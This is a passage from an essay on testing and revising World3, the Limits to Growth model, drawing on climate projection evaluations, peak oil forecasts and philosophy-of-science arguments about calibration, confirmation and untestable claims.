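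Their aim was confidence, which grows as a model passes different kinds of tests. Lane (2015), in *Validity is a matter of confidence*, shows that the idea was not peculiar to system dynamics, since writers on simulation had used the word in the same way by 1971. But people can be confident in a bad model. The demanding tests also tend to be dropped. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, compared the 1980 list with a later textbook list of 12 tests and found that the later list left out the tests of prediction.

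Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, explains that the field gave little weight to matching the past because a modeler with enough freedom can fit any data as closely as desired. He therefore recommended setting parameters from evidence more detailed than the model's own variables, such as engineering data, interviews and surveys. This leaves the whole record of historical totals available to test the model. The 1972 team did not consistently set parameters this way, which is why Turner began his comparison in 1970.

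Sterman also wanted modelers to ask what kind of error they had. He split the average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = (mean of model − mean of data)² + (spread of model − spread of data)² + 2 × (1 − r) × spread of model × spread of data

Here the spread is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the two series. The first part is a constant gap. The second usually reflects a wrong trend or swings of the wrong size. The third is year-to-year mismatch, which is harmless in a model of long-run growth. A large gap or a wrong trend calls for a revision, but adjusting parameters to remove the year-to-year mismatch is mostly fitting noise.

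### Open systems

Forrester and his colleagues thought nobody could prove a model valid. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gave a logical argument for this, while US agencies were using models to judge the safety of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

Their example is a writer who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, and she is out. Her statement seems false until it turns out that her mother has died. It was incomplete because it didn't list every circumstance that could change her plans. Only a closed system, such as a proof in logic, lists everything that matters. A model of groundwater or of the world economy never does, so a failed prediction may reflect something outside the model. A successful prediction doesn't prove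 the model right either, just as finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining.

Oreskes and her colleagues reached two conclusions that matter for revisions. The first is that different models can give the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel so that a faulty model looks correct. The second is that the usual check on a calibrated model is weaker than it sounds. Hydrologists often fit a model to one half of the data and compare it with the other half, but the match is usually poor, so they adjust the model again. Oreskes and her colleagues count this adjustment as more calibration and call the resulting match "forced empirical adequacy".

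They had evidence that such matches do not last. In five cases, researchers checked a groundwater model against what happened later, and none of the models had predicted it accurately. Some misrepresented the system, and in other cases conditions changed in ways the modelers had not foreseen.

The paper acknowledges that its argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so the argument cannot separate a good model from a bad one and is of limited use to a critic of World3. The paper concludes that confirmation comes in degrees, and that a model is more useful for challenging what people believe than for supporting it.

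### Using the same data twice

Many climate scientists have gone further than Worrall and held that data used to calibrate a model can never count in its favor. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) uses probability to argue that this is a mistake.

They compare two simple models, a straight line y = a × t + b and a curve y = a × t² + b, where a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 16 versions of each model. Suppose the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, with a typical error of 1. Each version then gets a score of e^(−½ × sum of squared errors), so a perfect fit scores 1.

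| | Best version | Its score | Average score of all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | a = 2, b = 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Curve | a = 1, b = 1 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

The three observations determine the best values of a and b, which is calibration. They also favor the line over the curve by about 250 to 1, which is confirmation. A single calculation gives both results, so the observations are not counted twice.

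Averaging a model's fit over all its versions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, gives the model little credit if only a few versions fit or if the ones that fit were implausible to begin with. The 2023 search that fitted 35 of World3's parameters has the second problem, because its best version needs more workers than there are people of working age. An impossible value has no weight in the average, so the good fit it produces adds no credit to the model.

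Steele and Werndl found the method in use in climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann had compared models of past warming that included both natural and human causes with models that included only human ones. They tried a wide range of values for the cooling effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that nobody had measured well. The versions that best fitted the temperature record all included natural causes, and the same record halved the range for the aerosol effect.

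The argument compares models with one another, so it may show only which of several poor models is least bad. A modeler also cannot count the same evidence twice, just as a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring cannot become surer by looking at it again. Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* calls the usual intuitions about unused data "too crude" but does not dismiss them. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl 2016) finds partial support for them in cross-validation, in which a researcher repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

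### Climate projections with the wrong emissions

Climate researchers can separate a wrong input from a wrong model. RealClimate (2019) explains that a model with perfect physics can still make wrong projections if its makers assumed that the air would hold 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some did. The actual figure was about 414. Future emissions depend on what people do, which physics cannot predict.

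Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, and compared each with what happened between its publication and 2017 or the end of the projection. They judged every projection in two ways. One was simply the warming over time. The other was the warming relative to forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and similar factors:

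implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter. The comparison did not rerun the old models. It divided each model's projected warming by that model's projected forcing, then did the same with the observations, so a wrong guess about emissions largely drops out.

| | Warming over time | Warming relative to forcing |
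|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Average skill of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Skill of Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Skill of Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Skill of Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Skill of Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

A skill of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting no change at all.

The best-known projection in the set is Scenario B by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. It projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred. But its forcing grew 27 percent too fast, mostly because its estimates of methane and the gases used in refrigerators were too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that its warming per unit of forcing was about 21 percent too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

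Correcting the input made five projections consistent with observations and made Mitchell's inconsistent, but average skill did not change. Several models from the early 1970s responded too strongly because they left out the time the ocean takes to warm. Their forcing was also too low because carbon dioxide was the only greenhouse gas they included. The two errors had cancelled, as Oreskes and her colleagues warned could happen.

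The correction is fair for two reasons that have little to do with climate. Other researchers had measured the forcing without looking at how well the old projections did, and Hausfather and colleagues applied the same rule to all 17 projections, including those it made look worse. But estimates of past forcing are uncertain, and a wide range makes it easier for a projection to pass. The method also breaks down when the assumed path is too far from the real one, as with Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stops growing after 2000. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart from the UN climate panel's sixth assessment, shows a selection of the projections with and without the correction.

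World3 cannot be corrected in quite the same way. By 2017 anyone could look up how much carbon dioxide people had emitted, but nobody can look up how much ore and fuel the earth held in 1900.

### Peak oil and the growing total

Forecasts of peak oil, the moment when world oil production starts its final decline, depend on a number much like World3's stock. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, assumed that production follows a bell-shaped curve whose area equals all the oil that people will ever recover. Production then peaks when about half of that total is gone. The forecasters who followed him used different totals:

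| Forecast | Assumed total (billion barrels) | Expected peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | 1,250 | About 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | 1,350 to 2,100 | 1990 to 2000 |
| Colin Campbell, 1989 | 1,575 | 1989 |
| Campbell and Jean Laherrère, 1998 | 1,800 | Before 2010 |
| Kjell Aleklett and Campbell, 2003 | About 1,900 | About 2010 |
| Kenneth Deffeyes, 2005 | About 2,000 | Late 2005 |

World oil production in 2000 was about 25 billion barrels, twice the peak Hubbert had predicted, and it kept rising. By the mid-2010s people had burned more oil than he estimated in 1956 could ever be recovered.

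Campbell's figures are the clearest series, because one person kept revising them. Between 1989 and 1998 his estimate of total recoverable oil rose by 225 billion barrels. The world pumped roughly 210 billion in those nine years, so the amount he thought was left hardly changed, yet the expected peak moved from 1989 to some time before 2010. The economist Michael Lynch argued in 2003 that the method was flawed because it treated the total as fixed by geology, when it also grows with knowledge, price and technology. The series was degenerating by Lakatos's standard, since each new total was raised to account for oil that companies had already found.

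But the forecasters have a reasonable defense. Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast covered conventional oil and left out sources such as tar sands. The International Energy Agency later put the peak of conventional crude in 2008, within the period they had forecast. They underestimated how quickly other oil, above all from American shale, would fill the gap. Their restriction to conventional oil was not an excuse, because they had stated it in advance. It would be an evasion to add the word "conventional" to an old forecast only after total production had kept rising.

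### Five questions about a revision

These arguments and cases suggest five questions to ask about any change to a model:

1. Does evidence independent of the failure support the new value?
2. Did the modelers declare the change?
3. Did they score the old version first?
4. Could the new version fail in a way the old one could not?
5. Has anyone tested it on data that nobody used to fit it?

The climate correction was convincing because independent evidence supported it. Le Verrier had no independent evidence for Neptune in the summer of 1846, because all his numbers came from the errors in the orbit of Uranus. But those errors were detailed enough to be evidence themselves, since they covered decades of positions and a planet in the wrong part of the sky could not have produced them. If an economy keeps growing after a model shows it shrinking, that is much weaker evidence for a revised resource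 stock, because any sufficiently large stock would explain it. The less a model's failure narrows down the possible explanations, the more independent evidence a revision needs.

Declaring a change lets readers trace a new result to its cause. Sanderson also asked modelers who rely on educated guesses to always show how much their results depend on those guesses. The 2004 edition only partly declared the lower extraction costs in its doubled-stock run. Openness can also mislead. Campbell published all his totals, but each forecast looked reasonable on its own, and readers can see the pattern only by comparing the old figures with the new one.

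Lakatos's public record requires people to score the old version before they replace it. The score has to cover the inputs as well as the result, because a score of the result alone can lead to the wrong repair. On warming over time, Mitchell's 1970 model has the second-highest skill of the 17 projections and Hansen's Scenario B has one of the lowest. A modeler who went by those scores would have kept Mitchell's physics and rebuilt Hansen's, when they should have done the reverse.

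Popper would have put the most weight on whether a revision makes a new prediction that could fail. The Vulcan hypothesis made one and was wrong, so a change can pass this test and still be a mistake. A change can also look like an evasion and be right. Some of the energy in one kind of radioactive decay seemed to vanish, and in 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli saved the law of energy conservation by proposing a particle that carried it away. He feared that nobody could ever detect it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines did so in 1956, but until then the correct repair had looked much like an excuse because the instruments to test it did not exist. A modeler whose change cannot yet be tested can at least say what observation would count against it, and roughly when somebody could make that observation.

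Unused data are the strongest test, although Steele and Werndl show that a model can earn some support without them. A model can still pass this test with a false assumption. Hubbert's 1956 paper also forecast that United States oil production would peak around 1970 if the country's total was 200 billion barrels. Production did peak in 1970 and fell for most of the next 38 years, until shale drilling reversed the decline. In 2018 the country produced more oil than it had in 1970. Almost four decades of successful prediction had not tested the assumption that 200 billion barrels was all there was, because companies had not yet drilled the shale that held more. World3 has the same problem as long as extraction costs stay flat. Unused data help only if the old and new versions of a model make different predictions about them.

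## Collapse under every stock estimate: robust result or untestable claim?

When World3 starts with twice the resource stock, its economy grows for longer and then collapses from pollution instead of scarcity. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* conclude that no new evidence about resources could count against it. Its defenders reply that a conclusion that holds for any stock is stronger than one that depends on a guess about the stock's size.

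### The charge

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg (2012), in *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now*, went through the 1972 runs in order. In his account, finding more resources "doesn't matter" because pollution causes the collapse even with double or infinite resources. If people then control pollution, farmland runs short, and industry runs short of capital as more goes into farming. Lomborg called the authors' disclaimer of exact predictions "sophistry". In 2009, he and Rubin had consigned the book to "the dustbin of history". Herrington quotes the phrase and suggests that such dismissals explain why so few people checked the scenarios.

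The charge can be put as a formula:

chance of collapse = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Suppose s is the probability that the original stock is right, p is the chance of collapse if it is, and q is the chance of collapse if the stock is twice as large. If p and q are both 0.9, the overall chance of collapse is 0.9 whatever s is, and a geological survey that proved the larger stock would not change it. If q were only 0.5 and s started at 0.5, the same survey would lower the overall chance from 0.7 to 0.5.

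So Lomborg is right that evidence about the stock cannot count against the conclusion if p and q are equal. Other evidence still might, depending on why q is high. In World3, q is high because of the pollution sector.

The formula also constrains its defenders, because someone who thinks collapse is equally likely with any stock cannot count signs of scarcity as evidence that it will come. Those signs bear only on its cause and date. Yet in the abstract of his 2014 paper, reproduced in Quiggin's *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014), Turner cited peak oil and the falling energy return on drilling in support of the model's resource limits.

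Lomborg weakened his case by relying on the table of mineral reserves. He wrote that the book had 12 of its 19 materials running out before 2012, and treated this as one of the project's forecasts. Dennis Meadows replied in *Foreign Affairs* that the table had no connection to the scenarios, and that the team had dropped it from later editions without affecting the results. Meadows was right about the model's output, but the 1972 book had used the table to defend its estimate of the resource stock.

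### Robust to what?

In a letter to *American Scientist*, Héctor Mato asked why, if the stock was uncertain enough to double, it should not also be halved (Mato and Hayes 2012). He said he would trust the model a little less if halving and doubling gave much the same result. Brian Hayes pointed him to an online version of World3 in which anyone can set the stock from one-eighth to 32 times the original. Hayes wrote that a smaller stock generally makes the collapse come sooner, while a larger one delays it and makes it worse.

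This partly answers Mato's worry, because World3 does respond to its inputs, as any useful model must. Changing the stock changes the date and severity of the collapse, and only the shape of the curves stays the same.

Castro and Jacovkis (2015) argued in *Global models and applied mathematics* that a huge number of experiments with different parameters and starting values is needed before anyone draws firm conclusions from a global model. They thought that modelers often back their models more than they should. Castro had argued in 2012 that it was premature to infer an imminent collapse from simulations. But Castro and Jacovkis also wrote that when a model gives an unexpected result, sometimes the expectations should change and not the model.

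Heath and colleagues later ran the 1972 model a million times with randomly varied parameters, and more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the reference run. Runs without a sudden downturn were rare. The amounts varied far more than the shapes. The standard deviation of population reached 43 percent of its 1970 value, and that of pollution reached 3.6 times the 1970 level.

This is good evidence that small errors do not change the model's general behavior, but it hardly tests a doubled stock. Heath and colleagues assigned a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent to parameters based on intuition. If they treated the resource stock that way, a doubled stock lies at least five standard deviations above the usual value, and chance would produce one at most about once in 3.5 million runs. They also changed only the model's numbers, not its equations.

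Heath and colleagues wrote that World3 is "nearly guaranteed" to produce a collapse because it has no renewable resource sector. If the model's equations nearly guarantee a collapse, it will survive a change in the starting resource stock, and its survival is little evidence about the world. Heath and colleagues did find some outside support in a 2012 energy study by Dale and colleagues, which included renewable sources. Total energy production in that study still fell sharply after 2060, despite strong growth in renewables. The similar decline in a differently built model is useful evidence, although it is a decline in energy production rather than population.

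Changing the assumptions about technology does remove the collapse, as it did in the Sussex group's 1973 rerun and in Scenario 0 of the 2004 update. Sjøvaag's *From The Limits to Growth to 2052* cites the economist Lecomber, who explained why modelers using the same program disagreed so much by their different views on technical progress, on what the economy would produce, and on how easily one material could replace another. Lecomber added that the Sussex result showed only that endless growth was logically conceivable, not that it was probable or even possible in practice.

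Within World3, the collapse is robust to the size of the stock but sensitive to the pace of progress. That robustness would reassure a critic who doubted only the stock estimate of a trillion units, but most critics doubted the pace of progress.

Some runs avoid collapse, but counts of them differ. In his reply to Lomborg, Dennis Meadows said that seven of the twelve 1972 runs portray collapse and five show possibilities for a sustainable future. Sjøvaag finds only two that avoid overshoot and collapse before 2100. Meadows's five seem to be the runs with deliberate limits on growth, whether or not the limits worked. In one of them, the world waits until 2000 to act and still collapses.

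On either count, these runs refute the claim that World3 can only produce disaster. They do not make the main conclusion easier to test, because it concerns a world that keeps growing, and growth stops in the successful runs.

### "Patterns, not predictions"

Dennis Meadows told Lomborg that the team was interested in "patterns, not predictions". Turner (2008) had likewise written that World3 was not intended to be predictive, and Sjøvaag calls it a factual error to think that the model forecast the future.

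Meadows had used different words six years earlier. In a preface to the Russian edition of the 2004 book, dated 2 November 2006, he asked readers to notice that he and his colleagues had not changed their forecasts. He wrote that they had only updated the data and added the results of many international studies to confirm the original conclusions. He warned that present trends would destroy the foundations of industrial society in the first half of this century unless people made considerable changes.

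The authors changed more than the data, since they altered the model in 1992 and had doubled the stock in most scenarios by 2004. He was right that the conclusions stayed the same, but if they were never sensitive to the stock, reaching them again with a new stock is no extra evidence for them.

In their 1992 summary, Meadows and colleagues called Scenario 1 "not a prediction" and one possibility among many. They also wrote that collapse within a few decades was the most likely result if the world did not change significantly. A modeler can consistently decline to predict any one curve and still believe that most plausible curves turn down. But "most likely" is a claim about the real world, and saying that the curve was only a scenario does not defend that claim.

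Hayes noticed the same gap between the disclaimers and the blunt statements about the future, and concluded that World3 was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". He also pointed out that its builders offered it as a guide to policy. Forrester recommended to a congressional committee in the 1970s that governments curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. A policy that painful needs stronger support than a scenario presented as one possibility among many.

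The authors do have a serious reason for making their forecasts conditional. Tarasova, who edited the Russian translation, explains that any prediction about a society can change its policies and so defeat itself. But this reasoning can excuse any outcome, since a collapse could be taken to show that the model was right, and the absence of one that the warning worked.

The forecast of collapse assumes that the world does not change course, and this condition can be checked. The runs that avoid collapse require a ceiling on industrial output per person, and no government has adopted one. Meadows complained in 2006 that politicians were still trying to follow the beaten path and that people had spent 35 years denying obvious facts. By Meadows's account, then, the world has not taken the steps that would release it from the forecast.

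### Carbon dioxide as World3's pollution

With the doubled stock, the conclusion depends on what World3 calls persistent pollution. Lomborg complained that the 1972 book never made clear what this was or how it would kill many people. He used air pollution as a substitute and found that the risk of dying from it had fallen over the past century.

Meadows and Randers, who co-wrote the book, corrected him differently in the same set of replies. Meadows said that the variable stood for long-lived toxic substances, from which the team had explicitly excluded air pollution. Randers wrote that the world was heading for something unpleasantly similar to the book's persistent pollution scenario, "with carbon dioxide as the persistent pollutant". Ten years later Herrington called the doubled-stock run the "climate change approximate scenario".

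The 1972 book already discussed carbon dioxide as a pollutant that was building up exponentially. Herrington's account of the past half-century, in which people avoided the resource limit by finding and extracting more fossil fuel and so ran into a pollution limit, is also fair as history. The doubled-stock run had shown that order of events in 1972. The book deserves some credit for this, though limited, because World3 had few other limits that a world rich in resources could run into.

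But reading the variable as carbon dioxide changes the model's implications. Randers gives carbon dioxide a half-life of 100 years. World3's pollution has a half-life of a year and a half at 1970 levels, though it lasts longer as it accumulates. At those rates, ten years after emissions stopped, 93 percent of the carbon dioxide would remain, compared with about 1 percent of World3's pollution. In the model, a world that cut its emissions in time would recover fairly soon, as in Scenario 10 of the 1992 edition, where pollution starts to fall by 2040. A warmer climate would recover much more slowly.

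This makes the new reading a revision, although nobody changed the code to make it. On the five questions about revisions, it does well on independent evidence, since climate scientists have measured the gas and its effects independently of World3. It does poorly on a declared change and on a new test. Nobody who uses the reading has replaced the model's pollution equations with ones that describe warming, run the model again and reported whether it still collapses.

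The evidence for climate change therefore supports Randers's concern about warming, but it supports the doubled-stock run only loosely. In his book *2052*, Randers forecast warming of two degrees Celsius above preindustrial levels by 2052 and three degrees in the decades after. He could be right about the temperatures while World3 is wrong about food, because the effect of warming on harvests and lives is a separate question. Nordhaus, for example, estimated in 1992, on thin evidence, that warming would cost little.

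### Claims with dates and claims without

Global models can fail plainly when their builders commit to something definite. Castro and Jacovkis recall that in the 1980s runs of a model called GLOBUS showed the political systems of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland as more stable than those of Western Europe. World3 and its users have made definite claims too:

| Claim | When | State of the evidence |
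|---|---|---|
| Food per person peaks, then drops by 70 percent (1972 reference run, as Lomborg reads it) | Peak in 2010 | Still rising in the late 2010s |
| Collapse begins (Turner's 2014 paper) | About 2015 | Did not happen |
| Industry, food and population start to fall (Nebel and colleagues) | 2024 to 2030 | Open |
| Welfare stops rising, then collapse sets in (doubled-stock run, as Herrington reads it) | About 2030, then about 2040 | Open |
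| Present trends destroy the foundations of industrial society (Dennis Meadows, 2006) | By 2050 | Open |
| Growth on a finite stock ends | No date | None possible |

Lomborg wrote in 2012 that it might be too soon to definitively falsify the forecast of collapse, so even he thought the forecast could be tested.

Lomborg reports that food per person grew by more than 50 percent between 1970 and 2010 in the 1972 run, while the actual calorie supply grew by a little over 25 percent. World3 measures food in vegetable-equivalent kilograms, which give meat a heavy weight, so calories probably understate the real growth. The absence of the predicted peak is stronger evidence against the run than this gap in growth. Heath and colleagues also found that death rates had stayed well below the reference run.

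Turner's date for the collapse soon proved wrong. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, the University of Melbourne's summary of his paper, said to expect the early stages of collapse soon. The economist John Quiggin disagreed, and wrote that he would be around in 2016 to admit it if he was wrong, unless the collapse was even faster than Turner projected. He did not have to, as output per person, which Heath and colleagues estimated from GDP, was above the reference run by 2017, when their data ended.

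Branderhorst dated the end of rising welfare in the reference run to about 2020 and the collapse to about 2030. Welfare did dip at the start of the 2020s, but because of a pandemic, which World3 does not model. Since a prediction can come true on time for the wrong reason, it should name a cause as well as a date. In the doubled-stock run, the cause would be a measurable loss of harvests and years of life to pollution, and in the reference run it would be a rising share of industrial capital going into mines and wells.

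The last row of the table differs from the others because nothing that happens in any particular year could contradict it. Growth on a finite stock must end, but that is compatible with an end in 2030 or in 3000. Some of Lomborg's claims have the same weakness. He wrote that human ingenuity can ultimately supply far more resources than people need, but gave no date by which anyone could check. He also supported his optimism with economic scenarios from the UN's climate panel in which income per person grows 14-fold by 2100. That growth is a chosen assumption, much like the trillion units in World3.

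Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist, has defended the model for longer than most. His book *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011) contains two arguments that others have repeated. Randers borrows the argument that critics attacked the study fiercely because it challenged beliefs that many Westerners cherished. This may well explain the tone of the criticism, but it doesn't answer its content. Sjøvaag quotes the other argument, that systems dominated by feedback "often follow well-defined patterns", so a modeler can learn their behavior without exact numbers. That is a reasonable defense of studying the shapes of the model's curves, but not a reason to trust the dates it gives.

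Bardi has since moved closer to dating a collapse. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (Bardi, 2025) repeated his usual view that models are qualitative illustrations and not predictions, but added that this starts to change as the future gets closer. Discussing the recalibrated run of Nebel and colleagues, Bardi wrote that people were getting close to being able to forecast a collapse the way they forecast a tropical storm's path.

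He is right that time helps. The runs with different stocks have separated since about 2011, so each new year of data can tell them apart better than the whole 20th century could. But storm forecasters can measure a storm's current position and have tested their methods on many earlier storms. Nobody can measure World3's resource stock, and nobody has seen an industrial world collapse. Heath and colleagues think that only an actual collapse could begin to validate the reference run, by which time it would be too late to avoid. It would be easier to see that a run had failed. If industrial output per person is still rising after 2030, the recalibrated run is wrong, and a new fit that moves the decline to the 2040s would need evidence of its own.
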